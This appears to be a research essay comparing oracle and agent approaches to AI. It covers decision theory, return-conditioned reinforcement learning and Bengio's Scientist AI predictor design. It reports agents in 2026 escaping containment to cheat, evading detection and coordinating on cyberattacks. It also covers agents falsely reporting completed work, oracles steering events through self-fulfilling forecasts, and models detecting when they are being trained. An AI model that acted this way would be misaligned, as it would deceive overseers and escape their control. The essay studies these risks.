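Conservative Q-learning estimates the average future reward of each action. ESPER is the remedy that Paster and colleagues propose. The 0.80 for Connect Four is doubtful, because the paper's text says that the system asked for a return never averaged more than 0.2 there. ESPER did better whichever figure is correct. In the game 2048, using all 5 million frames of the record instead of 5 per cent of them made no difference to the system asked for a return.

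ESPER groups the recorded attempts by how the agent behaved and relabels each one with its group's average return. In the invented example, all 50 risky attempts, including the ten lucky ones, get the label 2, and the safe attempts get 6. The highest label is now 6, so asking the agent for a return of 6 produces the safe action.

In a long game it isn't obvious which attempts belong together, so ESPER trains a neural network to group them. The training favours groups that help to predict the agent's actions. It penalises groups that help a second network predict how the environment responds, because a group that makes the next random event easier to predict partly reflects luck. Paster and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited data, this kind of system can reliably reach a goal only if the goal gives no information about those random events. ESPER needs a fairly accurate model of the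 environment, and its results can vary with the details of training.

### Conditioning only on what the agent controls

*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) takes its title from the Stoic distinction between what people can and can't control. In its example, one action has a 1 per cent chance of returning 100, and another always returns 10. A system asked for a return of 100 chooses the first action and gets an average return of 1.

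"Dichotomy of Control" argues that ESPER has two weaknesses. It doesn't allow for randomness in the rewards themselves, and when two very different ways of behaving have the same average return, a system asked for that return may blend them. The paper's method gives each attempt a label that describes the agent's behaviour. Given the history and the current action, the label must have no mutual information with the next reward or the next situation, which means that knowing the label doesn't improve predictions of either.

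The method also learns the average return for each label. When the agent has to act, it samples many labels, picks the one with the highest average and behaves accordingly. This restores the comparison, with ways of behaving as the options and average return as the score. Yang and colleagues prove that the agent's average return will match the prediction if the record reflects the real environment and the training is perfect.

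One test uses a slot machine with two arms. In one version, the better arm pays 1 with probability 0.9 and the worse arm with probability 0.1, but the better arm accounts for only a tenth of the pulls in the record. The two arms therefore contribute equally to the successes (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1). A system asked for a return of 1 uses each arm half the time and averages 0.5, while the new method came close to the best possible average of 0.9. On a frozen lake where the agent could slip sideways, the methods did about equally well when the record came from a good player, and the new method did better when the record was poorer. It also generally beat the Decision Transformer on simulated robots with added noise.

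*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) partly defends the older approach. It attributes the reliance on luck to a mismatch between the definition of success and the measure the designers care about. Somebody who needs 10 to pay a debt, and has no use for 6, should take the risky action. If the two agree, imitating successes is a cautious improvement on the record. The slot machine fits this account, since 0.5 is well short of 0.9 but much better than the record's average of 0.18.

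The 2022 warning still applies to anyone who wants a high average return but asks for a high return. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) repeats the warning that, when outcomes depend on chance, asking for a high return favours actions with a high upper tail over actions with a high average.

### Control as probabilistic inference

A more mathematical approach can produce the same optimism. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) explains how to treat the choice of actions as inference. The designer adds a variable to the graph at each step to indicate whether the step was "optimal". The probability that it was optimal is proportional to e raised to the reward. The agent then assumes that every step was optimal and infers which actions it probably took.

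If every action has a fixed result, this favours plans with high rewards. If results depend on chance, supposing that everything went well makes it more likely that the agent chose well, but also that it was lucky. The score of an action becomes the logarithm of an average of exponentials. In the example with payoffs of 10 and 6,

risky: log(0.2 × e¹⁰ + 0.8 × e⁰) ≈ 8.4

safe: log(e⁶) = 6

The agent takes each action with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its score, so it takes the risky one about 92 per cent of the time. If we assume optimality, the risky action has a more than 99.9 per cent chance of paying 10. Levine describes this as assuming that the agent can partly control the environment's randomness. The size of the effect depends on the units of reward. If we divided every payoff by ten, the risky action would score about 0.3 and the safe one 0.6.

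The correction is to hold the environment's probabilities at their true values and let the inference change only the agent's choices. The scores are then the ordinary averages, 2 and 6, and the agent takes the risky action less than 2 per cent of the time. It still takes that action occasionally because the method also rewards varied behaviour. This is another form of the restriction to implementable actions, since the agent can choose what it does but not how the environment responds.

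### Mistaking an action for an observation

An agent can also go wrong even if nobody asks it for a high return. A sequence model predicts the next item in a sequence from the earlier ones, as a language model does with words. If its designers train it on records of an expert at work, it can imitate the expert by doing whatever it predicts the expert would do next.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses an example with two boxes to show what can go wrong. One box contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. The record includes which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not that the expert knew where the prize was. In this record, opening a box always leads to a prize.

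A model that imitates the expert has no idea which box to open, so it picks one at random. If it then treats its own choice like one of the expert's, it infers that the prize must be in the box it picked:

P(prize | opens box 1) = 1

P(prize | do(open box 1)) = 0.5

The location of the prize is a confounder because it determined both the expert's choice and what the expert found. It did not affect the model's choice. Ortega and colleagues therefore say that a model should condition on what it observes but treat its own actions as interventions, which means it can learn from an action's effects but not from the fact that it took the action.

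The false conclusions accumulate in a longer example about a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert pulls the best arm 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent of the time. The imitating model doesn't know which arm is best, so it starts by giving each a 20 per cent chance of being the best.

Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one, so a model that conditions on its own pull treats that pull as six-to-one evidence that arm 3 is best. The loss is three-to-one evidence against. Together they raise the probability that arm 3 is best from 20 to 33 per cent, so the model becomes more confident in the arm after pulling it and losing. If the model treats the pull as an intervention, only the loss counts as evidence, and the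 probability falls to about 8 per cent.

The conditioning model settled on a wrong arm in two of three 20-round runs. The intervening model was mostly using the best arm by the end of all three. Three runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains these results.

Language models face the same problem because they predict each word from text that includes the words they have already generated. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that tells a customer there are cheeseburgers on the menu. The customer says the menu has tacos, and the assistant agrees, but it goes back to cheeseburgers when the customer asks again. When a person writes confidently about a menu, that is evidence that they have seen it, but the assistant's own statement isn't evidence that it has. This difference matters less if the conversation already contains what a knowledgeable writer would have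 known.

The proposed remedy is to change the training so that the model chooses its own action at each step, and then an expert who knows the hidden facts shows what they would have done. Training raises the probability the model gives the expert's action, so the model learns how an expert would continue after a choice the expert didn't make. The expert must be available throughout training. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues considered it an open problem to get the same result from recorded demonstrations alone, however many there are. Once the model departs from a recording, the recording no longer shows what the expert would do next.

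### Causal influence diagrams

A designer can guard against both mistakes by marking in the causal graph which variables the agent sets. A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with three kinds of node. Decision nodes, usually squares, stand for the agent's choices. Utility nodes, usually diamonds, stand for what the agent is trying to increase. The rest are chance nodes, which the agent can't set directly. An arrow from a variable into a decision node means the agent knows that variable's value when it chooses.

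A decision node has no probabilities of its own, so the agent supplies a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action given what the agent knows. To evaluate a policy, the agent puts it into the decision nodes, leaves the chance nodes with their usual probabilities and calculates the expected total of the utility nodes. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected total.

For the risky and safe actions, the diagram is

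action (decision) → payout (chance) → reward (utility)

Asking for a return of 10 treats the payout as something the agent can choose. A diagram of the boxes example needs arrows from both the choice and the prize's location to what the agent finds. The expert's diagram also has an arrow from the location to the choice, because the expert knows where the prize is. The imitator's diagram lacks that arrow, so using the expert's diagram for the imitator produces the delusion.

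In a diagram of the AI projects, funding a team would be a decision node and project completion would be a chance node. But the designer can't learn from the diagram whether the agent controls a variable, and a designer who wrongly marks one as a decision will get bad advice presented with confidence.

Also, in the usual diagram, only the agent's information influences its decision. This leaves out both causes the agent doesn't know about, such as a parasite that affects its tastes, and predictors who have studied its program.

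### Decisions in sequence

In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Tom Everitt, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter put those causes back. Their agent is part of its environment, which has a hidden state that can influence both what the agent does and what happens to it. The agent acts, observes the result and acts again until a fixed end date. At each step, it has to predict the next observation, and they define three ways to do so:

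- An action-evidential agent treats its next action as evidence about the hidden state.
- A policy-evidential agent treats everything it plans to do as evidence, including what it would do in situations that may never arise.
- A causal agent treats its next action as an intervention, which isn't evidence about the hidden state.

There is only one causal version because intervening on the whole policy gives the same prediction as intervening on the next action. The predictions match because planned interventions, like the intervention on the next action, provide no evidence.

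The evidential versions lead to different choices in a problem about a parasite that makes people unwell and makes them like cats. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later meet a kitten that would be pleasant to stroke. A policy-evidential agent plans not to stroke any kitten it meets, counts this plan as evidence that it is healthy, and so doesn't pay for the doctor. An action-evidential agent gets no such evidence until it meets a kitten, so it pays for the doctor.

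The other sequential problems are versions of Newcomb's problem. In one, the agent can first pay $300,000 for a contract that would fine it $2,000 for taking both boxes. If the prediction hasn't been made yet, a causal agent signs, takes one box and leaves with about $700,000. In another, the agent can look into the opaque box before choosing. The evidential agents refuse to look, because they would take both boxes once they knew what was inside.

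| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| Newcomb with a contract | Don't sign, one box | Don't sign, one box | Sign, one box |
| Newcomb with a look | Don't look, one box | Don't look, one box | Indifferent to looking, both boxes |
| Kitten | Don't stroke | Don't stroke | Stroke |
| Kitten and doctor | See doctor, don't stroke | No doctor, don't stroke | See doctor, stroke |

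Everitt, Leike and Hutter judge a theory by how much utility its agents get. They regard neither causal nor evidential decision theory as the final answer, because the causal agent does badly in the Newcomb problems and the evidential agents do badly in the kitten problem. The question was still open in 2026, when *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* also argued that both theories misrepresent the causal structure of Newcomb's problem.

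All three agents, including the causal one, count their *past* actions as evidence about the hidden state. The parasite influences the agent, so an agent that remembers stroking a kitten has learned something about its own health. The advice to treat past actions as interventions applies to cases like the imitator's, where the location of the prize never influenced the agent. A language model's earlier sentences may be good evidence about its own training, but they aren't evidence about the menu unless it had some information about the menu when it wrote them.

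The causal version has a practical weakness because its choices can depend on how the designer describes uncertainty. The designer can describe the same uncertainty as a hidden fact or as randomness in how the environment responds, and both descriptions can give identical probabilities for everything observable. The evidential agents choose the same way under both. If the designer puts all the uncertainty into randomness, the causal agent chooses exactly as the action-evidential agent does. Everitt, Leike and Hutter knew of no general principle for choosing between the descriptions.

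### Language-model agents

The designers of a language-model agent don't usually write a decision theory into it, so researchers have to find out how it chooses. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions on problems like Newcomb's. One describes two exact copies of an agent playing a prisoner's dilemma. Another asks whether waking up late causes heart attacks if a gene causes both. The paper measures how similar two models are by how often their answers match. Random answers would match about 34 per cent of the time. The paper also reports that signals of similarity can lead models to cooperate.

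A model might cooperate with a near-copy of itself for the reasons that evidential and functional decision theory give. But it might also cooperate because it learned from human writing that people tend to be kind to those who resemble them. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter could compare how often the model cooperates with an opponent that reasons like it and with one that only shares its name or maker.

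Another experiment bears on whether a model gives its own words too much weight. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes stopping agents at 240 points in their written reasoning and adding one sentence. Some sentences said that the agent's second-favourite action was correct, while others named no action or supported the current favourite. Those favouring the second action shifted the agents' choices, mainly because of their content rather than the extra text, and had less effect later in the reasoning. Nothing in the agents' situation had changed, so they were treating a bare assertion in their own reasoning as a reason to act. Ortega and colleagues predicted this sort of error, but because the experimenters wrote the sentences, the result doesn't show how often agents mislead themselves.

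Agents also make poor estimates of whether they will succeed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested models on tasks where failure was costly. All of them were overconfident. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling which tasks they could do, although Claude models did improve. Some models became less overconfident after failing and then chose better, but others didn't. All the models made roughly rational decisions about which tasks to attempt given their own estimates, so they compared the options reasonably well but with the wrong probabilities.

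Agents can remain overconfident after finishing the work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that a Gemini agent, judging its own completed attempts, predicted success in 77 per cent of cases when the true rate was 22 per cent. False completions of this kind were very harmful in the calculation for the two AI projects. Suppose, for illustration, that handing in correct work is worth 1, faulty work is worth −1 and handing in nothing is worth 0. The agent would expect to gain an average of 0.54 by handing in its work, but would actually lose an average of 0.56.

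Both papers appeared before the strongest models of autumn 2026, so the gap may have changed. The agents tended to give the most accurate estimates when told to look for bugs in their work, but they were still overconfident. A designer who has a record of how often the agent's finished work passed an outside check can use that rate in the comparison instead of the agent's own estimate.

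## Comparing an oracle AI with a friendly AI in 2026

A developer in 2026 can start building something like a friendly AI or an oracle, which nobody could do in any practical sense in 2012. To work towards a friendly AI, the developer can train a general agent, a system that makes plans and carries them out, and try to align it. To work towards an oracle, they can build a non-agentic predictor, which estimates how likely things are and takes no other action. They can also run an agent and have a predictor check its proposed actions. A funder without a laboratory can pay for research on any of these.

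### Whether answering questions requires goals

Yudkowsky argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* that an oracle would need goals to decide how to think, although people who propose one often say it wouldn't because it would only answer questions. It would have to choose which information to look for, which methods to try and, if it improved itself, which changes to make to its own code. We overlook the effort that goes into buying a watch and learning to read it, so telling somebody the time doesn't feel like pursuing a goal. One of his examples of a badly built oracle is a machine that fills the universe with tiny users who ask tiny, easy questions.

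An oracle AI would have no basis for choosing between actions if, as some people suggest, it assigned infinite negative utility to any effect on the world except through its answers. Even a spinning hard drive moves objects outside the computer very slightly, and such disturbances can grow, so every action would score minus infinity. Yudkowsky thought that specifying which effects to allow was itself a large friendly AI problem, though he didn't claim that an oracle was impossible. In a comment under the essay, evidently his, he says the proper name would be "Friendly Oracle AI", because the builders couldn't skip any of the theory.

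If Yudkowsky was right, Armstrong had little reason to expect an oracle to be easier to complete than a friendly AI. The argument is most convincing for the machine he had in mind, which makes itself superintelligent. Language models learned to answer questions well through training that people designed, so a useful oracle may not need to rewrite itself. It's less clear whether that training left them without goals.

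### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed another way to avoid the problem when he criticised the Singularity Institute in 2012. He distinguished a "tool" AI from an "agent" AI. Both calculate which action would most increase some quantity. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool describes the action, its likely effects and some alternatives to the user. For example, an agent told to prevent human suffering might kill everyone, whereas a tool would list that plan alongside one for curing all diseases, and the user would choose to cure diseases.

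Armstrong replied in *Tools versus agents* (2012) that a real plan would not be so easy to read. It might be to fund one laboratory, run a certain algorithm and email a certain politician, and users would depend on the tool's summary to know where this led. If a good summary is one that people in the future would agree was good, "cure all humans" could score well as a summary of a plan to lobotomise everyone. The standard for summaries would then be as hard to get right as the goals of a friendly AI. Users also couldn't teach the tool by comparing summaries, except on toy problems, because they wouldn't know what the summaries described.

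He also pointed out that users can stop partway through a plan. They would soon abandon one that began with killing named people one by one, so it wouldn't achieve much. The plans that scored best would be ones that nobody wanted to stop, at least until it was too late. These plans would also tend to use the tool itself, perhaps by turning it into an agent.

Commenters under the post noticed that this depends on what the tool scores. There are two possibilities:

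P(result | do(carry out the plan))

P(result | do(show the plan to the users))

A tool that suggests plans can score each plan by what would happen if people followed it to the end, or by what would happen if they were shown it. Only the second method favors seductive plans, because the score depends on whether people will follow them. The first method assumes that they will, which is usually a mistake when choosing an action. Here it makes the tool safer, although the advice will be worse if people often give up halfway.

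Bostrom discussed both kinds of system in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He warned that a powerful search can find a solution nobody intended, and that software capable enough to manage its own search may start to behave like an agent. An oracle would also give its operators enormous power, which they might misuse.

One of Armstrong's commenters suggested a much narrower machine that would receive only some axioms and a statement, try to prove or disprove the statement, and then return to its initial state. It would have almost no information about the world. Another commenter thought such a machine would be useful but wouldn't change much until somebody gave it information about physics or people, which would make it more dangerous.

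### Answers that change the world

An oracle can affect events simply because people believe it. Suppose, with invented figures, that people ask an oracle how likely a bank is to fail this month. If it publishes 10 per cent, depositors stay calm and the chance is 10 per cent. If it publishes 99 per cent, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 99 per cent. Both forecasts are correct, but one has a smaller average squared error, which is p(1 − p) for a correct probability p:

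publish 10 per cent: 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09

publish 99 per cent: 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099

An oracle that chose its answers to minimise this error would ruin the bank.

In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes worry that an oracle judged on accuracy has an incentive to make the world more predictable, and that the most predictable worlds may be ones where everyone is dead. Asking the oracle to choose the answer with the best consequences would require giving it good values, which an oracle was meant to make unnecessary. They prefer a "consequence-blind" oracle, which ignores every connection between its answer and the world it is predicting.

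Such an oracle would have to ignore the effect of its answer on the people who hear it. It would also have to ignore anything its answer reveals about events it doesn't cause, such as what a similar oracle elsewhere is about to say. Causal decision theory already ignores the second. Rubi and Johannes want a version of it that they call "lonely", because the oracle must also ignore its influence on other agents.

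Developers can't make an oracle allow for the influence of its own forecasts just by training it on historical records. The records contain no cases where the oracle's forecast changed the outcome. An oracle that allows for its influence therefore fits them exactly as well as one that doesn't, and the difference appears only when people start using it.

Armstrong had proposed a "counterfactual" oracle, which predicts what would happen if nobody saw its answer. Its developers would hide a few answers at random and train it only on those. Rubi and Johannes point out that users who don't get an answer will probably ask again in different words, and then an answer on the same subject will influence events. If two companies had such oracles, each oracle would ignore the effects of its own forecast but account for those of the other's, so together they could still produce a self-fulfilling forecast.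 Predicting a world where nobody can build an oracle would avoid this, but the forecasts would be of little use for AI policy, and nobody knows how to train an oracle to make them.

A counterfactual oracle also estimates only what would happen if its forecast were hidden, such as P(bank fails | do(hide the forecast)). Its users often have to decide whether to publish the forecast, and for that they need P(bank fails | do(publish the forecast)) as well.

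### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes the most developed current case for the oracle route. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. This AI could speed up research, check the actions of agents and help people study how to build smarter AI safely. Yoshua Bengio, whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build it.

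Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They think language models can acquire goals that nobody chose in either of two ways. First, a model that learns to imitate human writing may also learn to imitate human drives such as self-preservation. Second, developers then reward the model for answers that evaluators like, so training favours answers for their effect on people.

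The design tries to remove both sources. It first separates facts from claims. If a company says its product is safe, the training data record that the company said so on a particular date, and the predictor estimates whether the product is safe (*AI Safety*, 2026). Only direct measurements, computed results and proofs count as facts. When people ask whether something is true, they should then get an estimate of how likely it is to be true, rather than a prediction of what somebody would say. Outside science and mathematics, however, nearly all the data are claims. Bengio and colleagues assume that the distinction will carry over to other subjects, but say that developers of a working system should test this.

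The second change is that training never rewards the predictor for what happens after people use its answers. It learns from a fixed set of data, and its developers can't choose between versions by how well they perform after release. A later version can learn from events after the release as part of a new data set.

An example in the paper shows what the formal version of this requirement rules out. A number moves up or down by one at each step. The predictor announces the chance of an upward step, and any chance it announces between 25 and 75 per cent becomes the actual chance. A predictor could push the number towards 5 by announcing 75 per cent whenever it was below 5 and 25 per cent whenever it was above, and all its forecasts would be accurate.

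The requirement uses the fact that up and down are interchangeable here. If a predictor leans upwards when the number is at −3, it must lean downwards by the same amount at 3. A predictor that steers the number towards 5 leans upwards at both, so it fails, but one that steers the number towards 0 passes. How much the requirement protects against steering depends on how many such symmetries the world contains, which the paper doesn't analyse.

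Scientist AI isn't consequence-blind in Rubi and Johannes's sense, because it can forecast the effects of publishing its own answers. The 2025 paper suggested predicting what would happen in a world where the system had no influence, but the 2026 design treats publication as an intervention. For the bank, the predictor would find that 10 and 99 per cent are both consistent. Separate software would choose between them by written criteria, such as preferring the answer with the lower predicted chance of harm. This would save the bank, but the people who write the criteria have to decide which consequences are better, which Rubi and Johannes hoped to avoid.

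### Checking an answer before release

The same software checks each answer before anyone sees it. If H is a harm that the designers have specified and c is the situation, the software compares

P(H | c, do(release the answer)) with P(H | c, do(withhold it))

It can carry out either action, so this compares implementable actions. It can check an agent's actions the same way, for example before the agent installs a software patch. The comparison also avoids Yudkowsky's hard drive problem, because tiny side effects count only if they make H more likely.

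The software measures each probability in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by a fixed amount or more. For example, an answer that raises the chance of harm from 1 to 3 per cent would add 1.1 to the log-odds, while one that raises it from 40 to 42 per cent would add 0.08. With a threshold of 0.5, the software would withhold the first answer and release the second, although both lower expected utility by the same amount.

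Small risks can also accumulate. If each of 100 answers multiplied the odds of harm by 1.05, the software would release them all, and a 0.1 per cent chance of harm would grow to about 12 per cent. Bengio and colleagues say that designers must therefore also limit the risk from the whole series of answers. They assume that withholding an answer is the safe choice, but it wouldn't be if the answer were a warning about an epidemic.

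### The claimed guarantee

The paper's main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose answers would make H too likely even with the check in place:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If we group predictors with random initial settings by how inaccurate they are, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the most that training could multiply that share by.

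Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many errors that all help the same harmful plan. Their example is a mental-health chatbot, where the predictor would have to miss the danger at 100 points in the chatbot's conversations with each of 100 users. If each miss had an independent 1 per cent chance, the chance of all 10,000 misses would be 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

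But the example is reassuring almost entirely because it assumes that errors are independent. If one predictor in a thousand (another invented figure) had a flaw that made it overlook this kind of harm everywhere, the share would be about one in a thousand, however many users there were. Bengio and colleagues expect such a widespread error to show up as inaccuracy during training, which must include questions about safety. That helps if the training questions are similar enough to the dangerous ones.

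They expect C to be modest because the training never rewards a predictor for bringing about a result, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) tells the public that the chance of a dangerous predictor is "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions. Those conditions include a small C and a small R, and nobody can calculate either. Testers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors of similar accuracy, but failing to find them wouldn't prove the claim.

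The theorem also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data, or agents that people build around the predictor. Yudkowsky's point about choosing how to think still applies to the Explainer, the part of the design that chooses which intermediate statements would help answer a question. The Explainer must write these statements in ordinary language, and the predictor estimates whether each one is true, so people can inspect the search. But the network might still have beliefs that it can't put into words, a problem that Bengio and colleagues accept they have only partly solved.

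LawZero's *Research* page also describes an experiment on existing language models. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one of several sentences, then asked the model which sentence it was. The models identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn to distinguish a disturbance used in training from one sometimes used afterwards, so a model might be able to tell when it is being trained. That would make tests of agents less reliable, and perhaps tests of predictors too. The experiment doesn't show whether Scientist AI would work.

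### Turning a predictor into an agent

Wei Dai thinks an oracle is a short step from a dangerous agent. Karnofsky's definitions support this view, because an agent does the same calculation as a tool and then acts on it. Anyone with a good enough predictor could write a program that uses it to find the action most likely to achieve a goal and then takes that action. Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantees don't prevent this. Language models provide some evidence that people will do it, because developers first trained them to predict text and then used them to build agents.

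Developers have commercial reasons to build AIs that act rather than only give advice. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay argued that an AI that only gives advice is slow because people have to carry out the advice, and that its owners would lose to somebody who built robots. Armstrong thought an agent would be much more useful for plans that involve research and experiments.

As a partial answer, Bengio and colleagues argue in the 2025 paper that a system can design experiments from its predictions without being an agent. According to the 2026 paper, a successful predictor would use the same kind of network, data and computing power as a standard language model and would retain the information it needed to predict text. It might therefore contain as much knowledge as competing systems, but most customers want a system that completes tasks. A company that kept adjusting the predictor to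 suit those customers would be selecting it for its consequences, which the design forbids.

A company could avoid this disadvantage by keeping its agent and using the predictor to check it. But in an interview quoted in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio said the checking system must be at least as smart as the agent. The company would then have to pay for two leading systems, and the predictor's developers would have to keep up with every advance in agents. *AI Safety* recommends adding other, partly independent controls.

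### How far each project has got

Armstrong expected an oracle to be easier to complete than a friendly AI. So far, developers have made much more progress with agents than with oracles. The leading companies sell general agents, although none has shown that its agents are aligned well enough to count as friendly AI.

The events of 2026 are the best evidence of what happens when alignment falls short. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio describes agents that escaped containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated on goals nobody had given them, including cyberattacks. Bengio is promoting an alternative, but he isn't the only source. METR investigated the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face and found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined in.

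These incidents show that developers can build a very capable agent that doesn't behave as they intended, which makes false completion a more serious possibility for the agent route. They don't show how often it happens, because a list of incidents leaves out the agents that caused no trouble. Companies may also learn from these failures how to align later systems.

Scientist AI has no comparable record because nobody has finished building one. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described it as still under development. The 2026 paper sets requirements for the step that separates facts from claims but gives no complete method for carrying it out. Nobody can yet measure whether the finished system would be as accurate as a leading language model, let alone whether it would be safer.

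LawZero started with $30 million and just over a dozen researchers, according to TRT World. In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* says LawZero will use the money for a larger research team, an office in Berlin and its own computing infrastructure in Canada. The new funding makes a serious test more likely. But Bengio had said that the first aim was to demonstrate the method, so that governments or companies would pay to train a system on the scale of the leading models.

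### Which way each factor points

| Factor | Basis | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Training a predictor gives it less reason to pursue goals | Argument, and a theorem with two unknown quantities | Favours the predictor |
| Capable agents can pursue goals that nobody gave them | Incidents in 2026, with no reliable rate | Counts against relying on present alignment methods |
| Accurate forecasts can steer events | Argument and simple examples | Counts against a predictor without an outside check |
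| People can turn a predictor into an agent | Argument, and the history of language models | Reduces the predictor's advantage, especially if its builders publish it |
| Agents are more useful to customers | Mostly argument, though companies have chosen to build them | Favours agents commercially, but not on safety |
| Capable agents exist, and a full-scale Scientist AI doesn't | Direct observation | Makes a completed predictor less likely to arrive in time |

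A company that already sells agents is unlikely to replace them with an unfinished predictor. It can release its next agent with its present controls, wait for better controls, or help develop a predictor that could check the agent. For this company, the 2026 incidents are the most relevant evidence, and the predictor's lack of a track record is a reason not to rely on it yet.

A funder has less reason to be deterred by the unfinished state of Scientist AI, because a modest grant could pay for work nobody has done. For example, researchers could train a small predictor on data that separate claims from facts, test it on subjects where it had seen only claims, and compare it with a language model of the same size. A poor result would count against the oracle approach long before anyone built a powerful oracle. If the method worked at this small scale, the funder would still need to ask who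 would control a larger version and whether they would turn it into an agent.
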